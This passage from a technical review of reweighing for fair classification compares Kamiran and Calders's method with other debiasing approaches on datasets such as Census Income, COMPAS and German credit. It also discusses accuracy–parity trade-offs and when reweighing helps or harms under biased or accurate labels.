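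Kamiran and Calders also compared their preprocessing with two earlier methods they had helped develop, a modified naive Bayes classifier and a modified decision tree. They looked only at Census Income results with a gap between 0 and 4 points. Preprocessing was more accurate than the best naive Bayes result and about as accurate as the modified trees. Their chart uses the same symbol for every kind of preprocessing, so it does not show how reweighing performed.

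### The price of parity

Kamiran and Calders also proved how much accuracy a classifier must lose when its gap shrinks. They start with a perfect classifier, which reproduces every label in the dataset, so any change to its predictions is a mistake. Rejecting a man whom the classifier would have selected reduces the gap, and so does selecting a woman whom it would have rejected.

If the number of people selected must stay the same, each rejected man has to make room for one additional woman. Let n be the number of people, n_m of them men and n_w women. As in massaging, one such swap reduces the gap by

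1 / n_m + 1 / n_w = n / (n_m × n_w)

It also adds two mistakes, which lowers accuracy by 2 / n. Dividing the second quantity by the first gives the price of each point of parity:

loss of accuracy / reduction in the gap = 2 × (n_m / n) × (n_w / n)

For the ten applicants, narrowing the gap by one point lowers accuracy by half a point, so closing their 40-point gap lowers it by 20 points. The loss per point is greatest when the groups are the same size. If women were only a tenth of the applicants, narrowing the gap by one point would lower accuracy by 0.18 points.

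If the number of people selected can change, changing predictions only in the smaller group loses the least accuracy, because each change there moves the group's rate further. Removing each point of the gap then lowers accuracy by a fraction of a point equal to the smaller group's share of the population. Women make up about a third of the records in the Census Income data. Removing the 19.45-point gap there would lower a perfect classifier's accuracy by about 8.6 points if the selection rate were fixed, and by about 6.4 points if the classifier could predict a high income for more women without changing its predictions for men.

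Reaching demographic parity lowers accuracy less for a real classifier than for a perfect one, because some of the predictions it changes were already wrong. Suppose a classifier has accuracy a, and someone reverses some of its predictions at random. Each reversal spoils a correct prediction with probability a and corrects a wrong one with probability 1 − a, so the expected loss is a − (1 − a) = 2a − 1 correct predictions per reversal. Kamiran and Calders prove that the accuracy lost is the perfect classifier's loss multiplied by this factor. The factor is zero for a classifier that is right half the time, since random reversals do not lower its expected accuracy.

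A developer can lose less accuracy by reversing the least certain predictions instead of random ones. If the classifier gives someone a 52% chance of a high income, reversing that prediction reduces expected accuracy only slightly. The loss grows faster as the developer has to reverse more certain predictions. Kamiran and Calders tested this on Census Income with a decision tree, a nearest-neighbour classifier and naive Bayes, using a separate cut-off for each sex. All three lost considerably less accuracy than with random reversals.

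The theorem gives a baseline for judging the decision tree trained after preferential sampling. The original tree had an accuracy of 86.05%, so the theorem's factor is 0.72. Reducing that tree's gap from 16.48 to 3.32 points by random reversals would lower accuracy by about 4.2 points with a fixed selection rate, or 3.1 points without one. Preferential sampling lowered it by 1.75 points, which suggests that the method mostly changed borderline predictions, as it is designed to do. A similar calculation for reweighing would need its exact figures.

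Both trees can also be compared with a classifier that predicts a low income for everyone in the Census Income data, which is right 76.3% of the time and has no parity gap. The original tree was 9.75 percentage points more accurate than this classifier and the new one was 8 points more accurate, so the treatment removed almost a fifth of the accuracy the tree had gained by learning from the data. Islam and colleagues warn that accuracy can mislead when one label is much more common than the other, as it is here.

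### Accuracy measured against biased labels

The theorem counts every departure from the recorded labels as a mistake. That makes sense if the labels are correct, but people often use reweighing mainly because the labels are wrong.

Suppose prejudice made the employers wrong about two of the ten applicants, so that they rejected applicant 7, a woman, and hired applicant 4, a man. A classifier that selects the right six people has no parity gap, but its measured accuracy is only 80% because its predictions differ from two of the recorded labels. A classifier that copies the employers' decisions has a measured accuracy of 100% but a true accuracy of 80%. In this case, the apparent loss of accuracy from achieving parity comes from correcting the employers' two errors.

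Kamiran and Calders used the recorded labels, so their experiments can show how far a classifier departs from past decisions, but not whether its new decisions are better. Testing that would require labels from a less biased source, such as a second panel of assessors who do not know the applicants' sex.

### Why selection rates matter

A classifier can reduce its parity gap just by selecting fewer people. Suppose it selects only one of the ten applicants, a man. The gap is then 20 points, half the gap in the original data, even though the classifier rejects every woman.

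Žliobaitė (2015), in *On the relation between accuracy and fairness in binary classification*, therefore proposes dividing the gap by the largest gap possible at the same selection rate. The gap is largest when the classifier selects men first and turns to women only when no men are left:

largest possible gap = the smaller of (selection rate / share of men) and ((1 − selection rate) / share of women)

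A classifier that selects one applicant in ten can have a gap of at most 0.1 / 0.5, or 20 points, so the classifier that hires one man reaches 100% of the maximum. The employers hired six people, which allows a gap of up to 80 points, so their 40-point gap is 50% of the maximum.

Žliobaitė tested the idea on the Census Income data. She trained on a random half of the records and tested on the other half, without sex as an input. In the test half, the rate of high incomes was 24.7% and the gap was 19.9 points, or 54.4% of the maximum.

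| Classifier | Training data | Selection rate (%) | Accuracy (%) | Gap (points) | Gap as % of maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | Original | 20.1 | 84.9 | 17.6 | 59.6 |
| Logistic regression | Massaged | 22.1 | 83.5 | 6.9 | 21.3 |
| Naive Bayes | Original | 14.4 | 81.4 | 10.9 | 51.3 |
| Naive Bayes | Massaged | 15.4 | 81.5 | 6.8 | 29.7 |
| Decision tree | Original | 19.6 | 85.0 | 17.9 | 61.8 |
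| Decision tree | Massaged | 22.9 | 83.5 | 6.1 | 18.1 |

Without any treatment, the gap is 10.9 points for naive Bayes and 17.9 for the decision tree, but the two are much closer as a share of the maximum gap possible at each selection rate, because naive Bayes selects fewer people. The untreated tree and logistic regression have smaller gaps than the data in points, but larger ones as a share of the maximum. Massaging reduced the gap by both measures, although Žliobaitė also found that it overshot at some selection rates and put men at a disadvantage. She did not test reweighing.

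Kamiran and Calders assume that a classifier's selection rate will stay close to the rate in the training data, but they do not report their classifiers' selection rates. Some of the differences in their charts could therefore arise because some classifiers select more people than others. A developer can avoid this problem by adjusting each classifier's threshold so that they all select the same number of people before comparing their gaps and accuracy.

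### Unstable classifiers

Kamiran and Calders conclude that preprocessing works better with unstable classifiers, whose predictions change a lot when a few training records change. Decision trees are unstable, whereas naive Bayes is fairly stable. To study this, they massaged the Census Income data and trained nearest-neighbour classifiers with every odd number of neighbours from 1 to 19. Using more neighbours makes the classifier more stable, because each one has less influence on the prediction. Both the gap and the accuracy rose with the number of neighbours, though all the gaps were below 4 points and accuracy varied by less than 2 points. They recommend an unstable classifier when a small gap matters most and a stable one when accuracy matters most.

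This advice may not apply to reweighing, because the experiment changed labels instead of weights. Its most unstable classifier, one-nearest-neighbour, ignores weights, and weights also have less effect on very flexible models. The opposite advice could well be right for reweighing, but the experiment does not test this.

For the same reason, Kamiran and Calders's statement that their methods work with any classifier is too broad. It is true of massaging and sampling, but not of weights.

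### Other limits of the experiments

Kamiran and Calders ran every learning algorithm with the default settings of the Weka software. This kept them from tuning the algorithms to favour their own methods. But default settings may suit the original data better than the treated data, or the reverse, and a developer would normally look for good settings for each. They tested many more combinations than they published, and say that the others gave similar results.

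Kamiran and Calders give no margins of error for their results, although they include the formula for a significance test when explaining why they measure the gap as a difference. With the group sizes in Census Income and selection rates of about 20%, the margin for the gap would be roughly three quarters of a point, so the gap of 3.32 points is distinguishable from zero but the gap of 0.11 points is not. Communities and Crimes is a much smaller dataset. If its two groups are about equally large and half of each gets the favourable prediction, the margin is more than 4 points, so small differences between methods on that dataset may be due to chance.

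The article also does not report true and false positive rates for each group, so readers cannot tell whether a smaller gap came from correctly identifying more high-income women, wrongly predicting high incomes for other women, or missing more high-income men.

The experiments use only three datasets, which do not represent the method's main purpose very well. The article's first example is an employment bureau with biased records of past hiring decisions, but none of the datasets contains such decisions. Two record people's incomes and occupations, and the third records crime in whole communities. Incomes reflect employers' decisions, but a person's recorded income can be correct even if the employer was unfair. Kamiran and Calders left out the German credit data, which are closer to the intended use, because the dataset is small. Removing people with middle-level professions from the Dutch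 census probably also made the task easier, since they are likely to be the hardest to classify.

The right gap for Census Income may not be zero. Žliobaitė, Kamiran and Calders point out in *Handling Conditional Discrimination* (2011) that the women in this dataset work an average of 36.4 hours a week and the men 42.4. If working hours are a legitimate reason for a difference in income, part of the 19.45-point gap is justified, and a method that removes all of it favours women over men who work the same hours. By this standard, a classifier that leaves a gap of a few points could be closer to the right answer than the one with a gap of 0.11 points.

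## How reweighing compares with other methods

Kamiran and Calders compared reweighing mainly with methods they had developed themselves. Other researchers have since tested it against methods that change applicants' attributes, the training procedure or the finished predictions. Some of these methods can keep the parity gap within a chosen limit, which reweighing cannot.

### Other routes to parity

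One approach is to change the attributes so that they reveal less about the group. Feldman and colleagues' 2015 method changes one attribute at a time. It ranks each person within their own group and gives people of equal rank the same value. For example, a woman who works typical hours for a woman gets the same value as a man who works typical hours for a man. Each attribute ends up with the same distribution in both groups, but combinations of attributes can still differ. Suppose half of each group have a degree and half have a driving licence, but the men have both or neither, while each woman has exactly one. The method then has nothing to change, but a classifier that selects only people with both will select half the men and no women.

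Calmon and colleagues (2017) change labels as well as attributes. They look for the smallest change to the data that brings the groups' base rates within a chosen limit of each other, without altering any one record too much. The limit applies to the data, so the gap between the groups' predictions can still exceed it. The search is slow because it has a variable for every possible combination of attribute values. Celis, Keswani and Vishnoi (2020), in *Data preprocessing to mitigate bias*, could not run it on a detailed version of COMPAS (a dataset about American criminal defendants) with about 140 billion possible combinations.

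Zafar and colleagues leave the data unchanged and add a condition to the training. A classifier such as logistic regression draws a boundary between the two predictions, and an applicant's distance from it shows how clear the decision is. This distance must be almost unrelated to the applicant's group. They use the distance because the parity gap is harder to optimise directly, but groups with equal average distances can still have unequal selection rates, just as groups with equal average scores can. Agarwal and colleagues train a series of classifiers, adjust the penalty for each kind of mistake after every round, and choose one of the classifiers at random for each decision. This resembles reweighing, except that the penalties are adjusted according to the gap in the predictions. Thomas and colleagues hold back part of the training data to calculate how large the gap could plausibly be,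 and return no classifier if that value exceeds the limit.

The remaining option is to train as usual and then change the decisions. A developer can lower the threshold for women and raise it for men until the gap reaches the chosen size. Kamiran, Karim and Zhang (2012) do this by giving every woman in a band of uncertain cases around the threshold the favourable prediction and every man in it the unfavourable one, and a wider band closes more of the gap.

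| Method | What it changes | Can it limit the gap in predictions? | Does it need a new applicant's group? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reweighing | Weights of training records | No | Only if the group is an input |
| Feldman | Attributes | No | Yes, to adjust the new record |
| Calmon | Attributes and labels | No, only the gap in the data | Yes, to adjust the new record |
| Zafar | Training condition | Indirectly | No |
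| Agarwal | Costs of mistakes | Yes, on the training data | Only if the group is an input |
| Thomas | Training, with a final check | Yes, with a chosen confidence | Only if the group is an input |
| Separate thresholds | Decisions | Yes, on the data used to set them | Yes |

None of these limits holds if future applicants differ from the people in the data.

### Eighteen methods on three datasets

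Islam and colleagues ran the broadest of these comparisons, with 18 variants of 13 methods. They call reweighing "Kam-Cal". They used the Census Income and German credit datasets with sex as the sensitive attribute, and COMPAS with race. In COMPAS, the favourable label means that a defendant did not reoffend within two years. They used logistic regression for methods that need a separate classifier.

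They measure parity by dividing the lower group selection rate by the higher one, so a ratio of 1 means parity. The table gives averages from five-fold cross-validation for the methods that aim at parity. The row for Zafar is for the version that puts parity before accuracy, and the last row is for the method with the band of uncertain cases.

| Method | Census Income: accuracy (%) | Ratio | COMPAS: accuracy (%) | Ratio | German credit: accuracy (%) | Ratio |
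|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No treatment | 84 | 0.27 | 68 | 0.57 | 77 | 0.82 |
| Reweighing | 77 | 0.79 | 61 | 0.94 | 72 | 0.96 |
| Feldman | 79 | 0.80 | 63 | 0.82 | 73 | 0.93 |
| Calmon | 75 | 0.89 | 64 | 0.78 | 76 | 0.99 |
| Zafar | 76 | 0.95 | 55 | 0.99 | 75 | 0.99 |
| Agarwal | 80 | 0.90 | 65 | 0.98 | 75 | 0.99 |
| Thomas | 72 | 0.98 | 62 | 1.00 | 73 | 0.99 |
| Uncertain band | 76 | 0.95 | 60 | 0.93 | 67 | 0.95 |

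Reweighing brought the groups' selection rates much closer together on all three datasets but lowered accuracy by 5 to 7 points. Agarwal's method did better on both measures on every dataset. On Census Income, the ratio of selection rates after reweighing was the lowest of any treated classifier in the table. It was just under 0.8, a common rule of thumb for disparate impact in American employment law.

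Reweighing also narrowed the differences in error rates, although that is not its aim. The gap in true positive rates fell from 9 to 4 points on Census Income, from 14 to 7 on COMPAS and from 6 to 3 on German credit. The gap in false positive rates fell from 8 to 1, from 25 to 9 and from 15 to 10 on the same three datasets, respectively. Agarwal's method achieved better parity on Census Income but left a gap of 29 points in true positive rates, so it treated people who actually had high incomes much less equally than reweighing did.

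The Census Income result looks worse on closer inspection, because the share of high earners that the classifier found fell from 56% to 21%. About 25% of people in the data were high earners, so the published averages imply that the classifier predicted a high income for about 19% of people without reweighing and only about 8% with it. If men still had the higher rate after reweighing, their rate fell from roughly 26% to 9%, while women's stayed at about 7%. The groups became more equal because far fewer men got a favourable prediction, and hardly any women gained. Accuracy after reweighing was 77%, only about 2 points better than predicting a low income for everyone.

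Islam and colleagues tested how often predictions on COMPAS change when only the person's race is changed. This happened for about 10% of people with no fairness method and 26% with reweighing. Kamiran and Calders withhold the sensitive attribute to prevent this.

Reweighing was at least as fast as the methods that only adjust decisions, and it took a tiny fraction of the time that the more elaborate data-repair methods needed. It reached its best balance of accuracy and fairness on Census Income with as few as 100 training records, although weights from so few records would be unstable.

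To test robustness, the researchers corrupted the COMPAS training data by swapping, distorting, or deleting and refilling values for half of the African-American defendants and a tenth of the others. Most methods that act before or during training lost 5 to 10% of their accuracy. Reweighing lost a further 2 to 4%, but its accuracy was already low, so it had less to lose. Methods that aim at parity generally stayed within 5% of their earlier fairness scores, while those that aim at equal error rates lost 8 to 20%. This is plausible because parity, unlike equal error rates, does not depend on which predictions are correct.

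It is not entirely clear which version of the method these results describe. Islam and colleagues write that the method draws a new training set using the weights, but they took their code from AIF360, which only calculates weights.

### Searching for better weights

A developer could keep the simplicity of cell weights but choose different values. Saini and colleagues tested this with a genetic algorithm, a search procedure that imitates natural selection. It starts with 20 random sets of cell weights between 0 and 2 and trains a model with each. Sets that give better combinations of accuracy and fairness are more likely to supply weights for the next generation, which also includes random changes. After 50 generations, the search has tried about 1,000 sets.

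They compared these evolved weights with Kamiran and Calders's formula and with equal weights on 11 datasets. Nine were public datasets of 303 to 6,172 records, and two came from screening for depression around childbirth at a Los Angeles hospital. They always trained a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees. They repeated the comparison on 20 random splits of each dataset into training and test data.

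Each method produced 1,000 models per division, so the researchers needed a way to score a whole collection. They first kept only the models that no other model beat on both error and parity gap, a set known as the Pareto front. They then calculated its hypervolume. On a chart with the error rate on one axis and the gap on the other, both from 0 to 1, this is the area containing every point that is worse than some model on the front. A single model with an error rate of 0.2 and a gap of 0.3 has a hypervolume of

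(1 − 0.2) × (1 − 0.3) = 0.56

When the goals were accuracy and parity, evolved weights had a significantly larger hypervolume than equal weights on all 11 datasets, and a significantly larger one than the formula's weights on 10. The advantage was less consistent for other goals. When the goals were accuracy and a fairness measure based on missed favourable cases, evolved weights beat both alternatives on only two datasets.

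The formula's weights did not perform significantly better or worse than equal weights. When parity was the goal, Saini and colleagues estimated a difference of 0.045 in the formula's favour across all the datasets together, with a 95% interval from −0.043 to 0.136. In the same analysis, evolved weights outperformed the formula by about 0.6 to 0.7. These numbers are probably on the statistical model's own scale rather than differences in area on the chart, because many of the hypervolumes were already close to 1.

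Hypervolume is a poor test of a method that gives only one set of weights. The genetic algorithm tried 1,000 different sets and could spread its models along the whole front. The reweighing formula gives a single set, so its 1,000 forests differed only in the random numbers used to grow them. The researchers also built the final fronts from results on the test data. This favours whichever method produces the most varied models, since some will do well on a particular test set by luck.

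Useless models can also increase the hypervolume. Suppose 60% of people have the favourable label. A model that predicts it for everyone has an error rate of 0.4 and a gap of zero, and adding it to the single model above raises the hypervolume from 0.56 to 0.74. The genetic algorithm can find such a model by setting the weights of all the unfavourable cells to zero, but the formula never gives them zero weight. Saini and colleagues recognise a related problem in an invented example of six people, where the gap falls from 75 to 25 points with no change in accuracy, only because two members of the better-off group lose their favourable predictions.

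A fairer comparison would make reweighing adjustable too, for example by raising every weight to a power between 0, which makes all the weights equal, and 2, which exaggerates their differences. Or it could choose one model per method without looking at the test data, as a developer has to do. Evolved weights might well still perform better, since in theory the best weights for parity usually differ from the formula's. But testing 1,000 sets of weights with ten-fold cross-validation means training about 10,000 forests, while the formula requires only one.

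The formula's small effect may also be due partly to the forests, because weights have little influence on fully grown trees. The result is therefore weaker evidence about logistic regression.

### Balancing the labels one to one

For a developer who cares more about equal error rates than about parity, Yu and colleagues propose a small change to the formula, which they call FairBalance. Each record gets the weight

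n_s / n_sy

which is the size of its group divided by the size of its cell. Reweighing gives every group the overall rate of favourable labels, whereas FairBalance gives every group a rate of 50%. For the ten job applicants, the weights, scaled to average 1, are 1.25 for hired women, 0.83 for rejected women, 0.625 for hired men and 2.5 for the rejected man. Each cell then counts as 2.5 people.

The reason for choosing 50% lies in the guarantee that logistic regression can give, that each group's weighted average score equals its weighted base rate, r. If T is the average score of the group's favourable cases and F that of its unfavourable cases, the guarantee can be written as

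r × (1 − T) = (1 − r) × F

T and F can each be the same in every group only if r is, a condition that reweighing and FairBalance both meet.

Only FairBalance also makes T + F the same in every group, because with r at 50% the equation becomes T + F = 1. With reweighing, r is 60% for the ten applicants, and the sums can differ. A group with T = 0.9 has F = 0.15 and a sum of 1.05, while a group with T = 0.8 has F = 0.3 and a sum of 1.1. Even FairBalance does not guarantee equalized odds, because one group could have T = 0.9 and F = 0.1 while another has T = 0.7 and F = 0.3.

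Yu and colleagues tested both methods with logistic regression on eight datasets, each randomly split 30 times. The table gives median results for the five largest datasets. The average gap is half the difference between the groups' sums of true and false positive rates. If a dataset has two sensitive attributes, the gaps are between the two most different of the four groups those attributes form. Each entry lists the results for no treatment, reweighing and FairBalance, in that order.

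| Dataset | Accuracy (%) | Gap in true positive rates (points) | Average gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census Income | 85 / 84 / 81 | 19 / 17 / 8 | 14 / 8 / 3 |
| COMPAS | 67 / 67 / 66 | 23 / 11 / 7 | 31 / 7 / 5 |
| Bank marketing | 90 / 90 / 84 | 13 / 9 / 7 | 9 / 4 / 2 |
| German credit | 76 / 75 / 72 | 25 / 12 / 21 | 29 / 16 / 15 |
| Credit card default | 81 / 81 / 69 | 4 / 1 / 17 | 6 / 5 / 13 |

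Reweighing reduced both gaps on all five datasets and lowered accuracy by at most a point. FairBalance usually reduced the average gap further but lost more accuracy, because it trains the model as if half of all cases were favourable, when the true share may be far from that.

On the credit card data, the gap under FairBalance was about 1 point when measured with average scores, as the theory predicts. But the decisions themselves became less equal, and the gap in true positive rates grew from 4 to 17 points. FairBalance was best or tied for best on the score version of the average gap in all eight datasets, and reweighing was in six. On the score version of the true positive rate gap, reweighing was best or tied in six and FairBalance in four.

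Yu and colleagues assume that the recorded labels are correct and do not measure parity, so their results do not show which method would be better for an employer with biased hiring records.

### Generating a new training set

Celis and colleagues use similar weights, but to generate new records. Their weights equalise the groups' base rates and sizes. They mix the weighted data with a uniform distribution, in which every possible combination of values is equally likely. They then find the distribution closest to this mixture that has the required average for each attribute, a technique known as maximum entropy. Training records drawn from this distribution can include combinations that nobody in the original data had. Unlike reweighing, the method lets a developer choose a target ratio below 1 for the data, though the classifier may not match it.

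A maximum entropy method was compared with reweighing by training decision trees on 10,000 records drawn from each distribution. On Census Income, the ratio of selection rates was 0.36 with the original data, 0.85 with reweighing and about 0.95 with maximum entropy. Accuracy was 80%, 78% and about 77%, respectively. Preparing the data took ten seconds with maximum entropy and less than a fifth of a second with reweighing, a small difference in practice.

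Reweighing and maximum entropy performed about equally well on a simple version of COMPAS with race as the sensitive attribute. On the detailed version, which has six racial categories, reweighing reduced accuracy from 66% to 41%, while accuracy with maximum entropy was about 64%. Very small racial groups with extreme weights are a likely cause, but the researchers do not investigate this.

### Simulated loan applications

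Researchers can rarely tell how much prejudice went into a real dataset's labels. Inácio, Kokkinogenis and colleagues (2025), in *Simulating Biases for Interpretable Fairness in Offline and Online Classifiers*, therefore simulated a society in which one group has more wealth, jobs and trust, and both groups apply for loans. In some versions they also raised the privileged group's loan scores and lowered the other group's by 40 to 60%, or made the privileged group larger. They trained boosted decision trees, which combine many small trees, on each of the 16 resulting scenarios.

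They ranked five treatments by a combined score for parity and equal true positive rates. Agarwal's method with a parity condition came first in all 16 scenarios, and reweighing came second in nine. Reweighing usually made the predictions fairer than no treatment did, but the researchers say the improvement was not substantial. It also lowered predictive performance in every scenario. But they measured performance against the simulated loan decisions, which in most scenarios included the prejudice they had added, so some of the loss may come from predictions that differ from unfair decisions.

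They also tried giving everyone in the disadvantaged group a weight of 1.5 and everyone else 0.5. This method never ranked first or second for fairness, probably because equal weights within a group leave its base rate unchanged. The model therefore still learns that members of the disadvantaged group are less likely to get a loan. This result supports the basic idea of reweighing, which is to weight each label differently within each group.

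In a second experiment, the data arrived in small batches and the model kept updating. Inácio and colleagues adapted the formula by calculating the cell shares from moving averages that give more weight to recent records. Reweighing was again fairer than no treatment in most scenarios, but the two versions of Agarwal's method ranked first and second in all 16.

### Why the studies disagree

The same method can give very different results in different studies, even with the same data and learning algorithm. Using logistic regression on Census Income, Islam and colleagues found that reweighing lowered accuracy by 7 points, while Yu and colleagues found a drop of 1 point. The two groups prepared the data differently, and Yu and colleagues also balanced race.

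The parity gap also depends on how many people the classifier selects. Ozdayi and colleagues also used logistic regression on this dataset, and their reweighed classifier had a parity gap of almost 20 points. Its true positive and true negative rates averaged about 82%. The figures from Islam and colleagues imply an average below 60%, because their reweighed classifier found so few high earners. Selecting so few people limits how large the gap can be, so the smaller gap in their study does not show that the weights worked better there.

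Comparisons also disagree because they use different learning algorithms. Islam and colleagues tested the methods on Census Income with five types of classifier, including random forests, nearest neighbours and a small neural network. Results varied considerably with the classifier for methods that prepare the data, but hardly changed for methods that adjust decisions. Islam and colleagues suggest tuning a classifier's settings separately for the treated data. A developer who keeps the settings that worked best without weights may underestimate how well reweighing can work.

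Results on small datasets vary a lot by chance. In the German credit data, which has 1,000 records, the median average gap after reweighing was 16 points, but the middle half of the results from 30 random divisions spanned 13 points. On Census Income, which has almost 49,000 records, the middle half spanned only 2 points. A comparison using one division of the German data could easily make a worse method look better, and several of the datasets in these comparisons are no larger.

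Which method performs better can depend on the measure. On Census Income, Agarwal's method beat reweighing on parity and accuracy but did much worse on equal true positive rates. A ranking or a hypervolume does not show such differences, so a developer should look for each group's selection and error rates.

### Choosing a method

If an organisation must keep the gap below a fixed limit and may lawfully use each applicant's group, separate thresholds for each group are the most direct solution. The developer can apply them to a finished classifier and adjust them without retraining. Islam and colleagues found that methods of this kind were 2 to 5% less accurate than others with the same goal, but they did not test thresholds chosen for the best accuracy at a given gap.

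If the decision must not depend on the group, training with a fairness constraint is the better choice, provided the developer can change the learning algorithm or wrap it in another procedure. Agarwal's method performed best against reweighing in these studies, but its decisions are partly random, which may be hard to justify to a rejected applicant.

Reweighing suits developers who can pass weights to an algorithm but cannot otherwise change it, and who do not have to meet a fixed limit on disparity. It is also fast enough to be worth including as a baseline when testing a more elaborate method. If that method does not clearly beat reweighing on several random splits of the developer's own data, there is little reason to accept the extra complexity.

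## When the method helps and when it harms

Whether a smaller parity gap is an improvement depends on why the groups' base rates differ, and the training data cannot show that. One group may have received fewer favourable labels than it should have, a problem known as label bias, or the groups may really differ. Both can produce the same records, weights and classifier.

### One dataset with two explanations

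Suppose a firm wants to predict who is suitable for promotion. It has records of 200 men and 200 women. Half of each group have strong references and half have weak ones, and managers have labelled each person suitable or unsuitable.

| Group and references | Labelled suitable | Labelled unsuitable |
|---|---|---|
| Men, strong | 80 | 20 |
| Men, weak | 20 | 80 |
| Women, strong | 40 | 60 |
| Women, weak | 10 | 90 |

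The base rate is 50% for men and 25% for women. If sex is an input, the most accurate classifier trained without weights selects the men with strong references and no women, because even among women with strong references, only 40% have the favourable label. Reweighing gives women's favourable records a weight of 1.5 and their unfavourable records a weight of 0.83. For every 100 women with strong references, the 40 favourable labels now count as 60 and the 60 unfavourable labels as 50, so the classifier selects these women too. Its decisions about men stay the same, and the parity gap falls from 50 points to zero.

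The records may look this way because the managers overlooked half of the suitable women. In that case, 80 of the women with strong references and 20 of the others are really suitable. The unweighted classifier classifies 100 of the 200 women correctly, and the reweighed one classifies 160 correctly.

The other possible explanation is that every label is correct. In that case, the unweighted classifier classifies 150 of the women correctly and the reweighed classifier 130, and 60 of the 100 women the reweighed classifier selects are unsuitable.

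The developer cannot find out by testing which explanation is true, because the test labels come from the same managers. Measured accuracy for women falls from 75% to 65% under either explanation, and more records of the same kind would not help. The developer needs outside evidence, such as assessments by people who do not know the candidates' sex, or later performance. For example, Blum and Stangl (2019) point out in *Recovering from Biased Data* that arrest rates for some crimes differ greatly between groups, although there is evidence that the groups commit those crimes at similar rates. If that evidence is right, arrest records are a biased label.

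### What weights can recover from biased data

Blum and Stangl also prove when weights can undo such a bias. They imagine an ideal classifier that selects the same share of two groups, A and B, and makes mistakes at random and equally often in both. The true base rates are therefore equal. The training data then misrepresent group B in one of three ways:

- Some of the group's favourable records are missing.
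- Some of its favourable labels have become unfavourable.
- Both happen at once, and some unfavourable records may be missing too.

They ask whether a classifier trained on unlimited amounts of this data will match the ideal one. As in the firm's example, it may treat the two groups differently.

Their weights are simpler than those of Kamiran and Calders. They change only the favourable records of group B, multiplying them by

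Z = (odds of a favourable label in group A) / (odds of a favourable label in group B)

For the firm's data, the odds are 1 for men and 1/3 for women, so Z is 3. Among women with strong references, the weighted counts are 120 favourable labels and 60 unfavourable ones. Among the other women, they are 30 and 90. The classifier therefore selects the first group of women and rejects the second, as the ideal classifier would. Blum and Stangl prove that this always works if wrong labels are the only problem and some favourable labels remain. It also works if missing favourable records are the only problem, since the weights then restore the original proportions.

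When both problems occur, the base rates can be equal even though many labels are wrong, and the weights then correct nothing. Suppose group B has 800 people, 200 of whom deserve the favourable label and can be identified perfectly from their features. Two thirds of the unfavourable records go missing, which leaves 200, and half of the deserving people then get the wrong label. Of the 400 remaining records, 100 have the favourable label. This base rate of 25% is the same as in group A, so every weight is 1. If slightly more than half of the deserving people were mislabelled, the classifier would reject all 200 of them.

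The theorem does not automatically apply to the standard formula, which is milder. Kamiran and Calders's weights bring both groups to the overall rate, which the wrong labels have already lowered. These weights were strong enough for the firm because it had as many men as women. If women made up four fifths of the records, the overall rate would be 30%. For every 100 women with strong references, the favourable labels would then have a total weight of 48 and the unfavourable ones 56, so the classifier would reject all women with strong references. In this example, the standard weights fail once women are more than two thirds of the records, whereas Z is 3 whatever the size of the groups.

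Another solution is to train without weights but require equal true positive rates. If the bias affects favourable records regardless of their features, the favourable records that remain are still a representative sample, so the ideal classifier still has equal true positive rates in the biased data. Under this constraint, a classifier that rejects everyone in group B must also reject everyone in group A, which would cause too many mistakes if group A is large. Blum and Stangl prove that the constraint can recover the ideal classifier even when records are missing and labels are wrong. For example, it does so if group B is at most a third of the population and the ideal classifier is wrong less than a quarter of the time.

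They reject a demographic parity constraint. If half of group B's favourable records are missing, an ideal classifier that selects half of each group in the real population will select only a third of group B in the data, and so appear to violate parity. Sharma and Deshpande (2023), in *How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?*, reply with exact conditions under which a parity constraint does recover the ideal classifier. It would do so with the firm's data, because wrong labels do not change anyone's references. Selecting everyone with strong references is the most accurate rule that satisfies parity, even when judged by the managers' labels.

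Sharma and Deshpande also show that Blum and Stangl's conditions for equal true positive rates are necessary as well as sufficient, and that the constraint still works when labels are harder to predict for some people than for others. But if the same kind of bias affects the data repeatedly, the constraint may no longer recover the ideal classifier after enough rounds.

These proofs assume that the bias is random within a group, which real prejudice may not be. Suppose the managers never recommend women who have taken parental leave but judge other women fairly. Reweighing gives more weight to the women they recommended, none of whom took leave. A classifier trained with leave as a feature will still reject those who took it, and it may accept too many of the other women. Blum and Stangl warn that the right weights depend on the exact form of the bias.

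### When the labels are accurate

Ionescu and colleagues studied the opposite case, in which the labels are correct and the groups really differ. They simulated patients so they would know the truth about each one. Each dataset had 10,000 patients, 7,000 for training and 3,000 for testing. Each patient belonged to group A or B and had three other attributes, all unrelated to the group.

The researchers simulated six conditions 3,000 times each. Group A made up 20% or 50% of the population, and 7%, 10% or 13.5% of its members had a medical event, compared with 10% of group B. The researchers trained six classifiers on each dataset, with and without weights. The classifiers were two versions of logistic regression, a decision tree, a random forest, boosted decision trees and a small neural network. All of them used group membership as an input and predicted the event for anyone whose estimated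 probability was at least 50%.

Reweighing made almost no difference when the groups had the same base rate. When group A was a minority with a different base rate, reweighing roughly halved the parity gap in logistic regression. The gap fell from 4.1 to 2.1 points when A had the higher rate and from 3.8 to 1.7 points when A had the lower rate.

Reweighing also brought the groups' miss rates closer together. The miss rate is the share of true cases that the classifier fails to predict, or 100% minus the true positive rate. When group A was the minority and had the higher base rate, the gap shrank from 10.3 to 2.1 percentage points. But 74% of this reduction came from missing more cases in group A, where the miss rate rose from 30.7% to 36.8%. The table shows how the harm to the group with the higher base rate depended on its size.

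| Group with the higher base rate | Share of population | Base rate | Rise in miss rate (points) | Extra missed cases per 10,000 members |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | 13.5% | 6.1 | 82 |
| A | 50% | 13.5% | 3.6 | 48 |
| B | 50% | 10% | 5.3 | 53 |
| B | 80% | 10% | 2.0 | 20 |

Reweighing harms small groups more because their weights are further from 1. The weights lowered the log-odds for the group with the higher base rate by 0.26 when it was the minority and by only 0.07 when it was the majority. This is equivalent to raising the group's threshold from 50% to about 57% in the first case and 52% in the second. The number of cases close to the threshold also matters. When the groups were equally large and the shifts were similar, the miss rate rose more for B than for A because B had more cases close to the threshold.

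Overall accuracy changed by less than 0.1 points for every classifier, so checking it would not have revealed the problem. For every 10,000 members of the minority, the weights removed about 154 positive predictions. About 82 of these were correct and 72 were false alarms, so their effects on accuracy almost cancelled out. In a total population of 10,000, the classifier missed about 16 more cases in the minority but found about 17 more in the majority.

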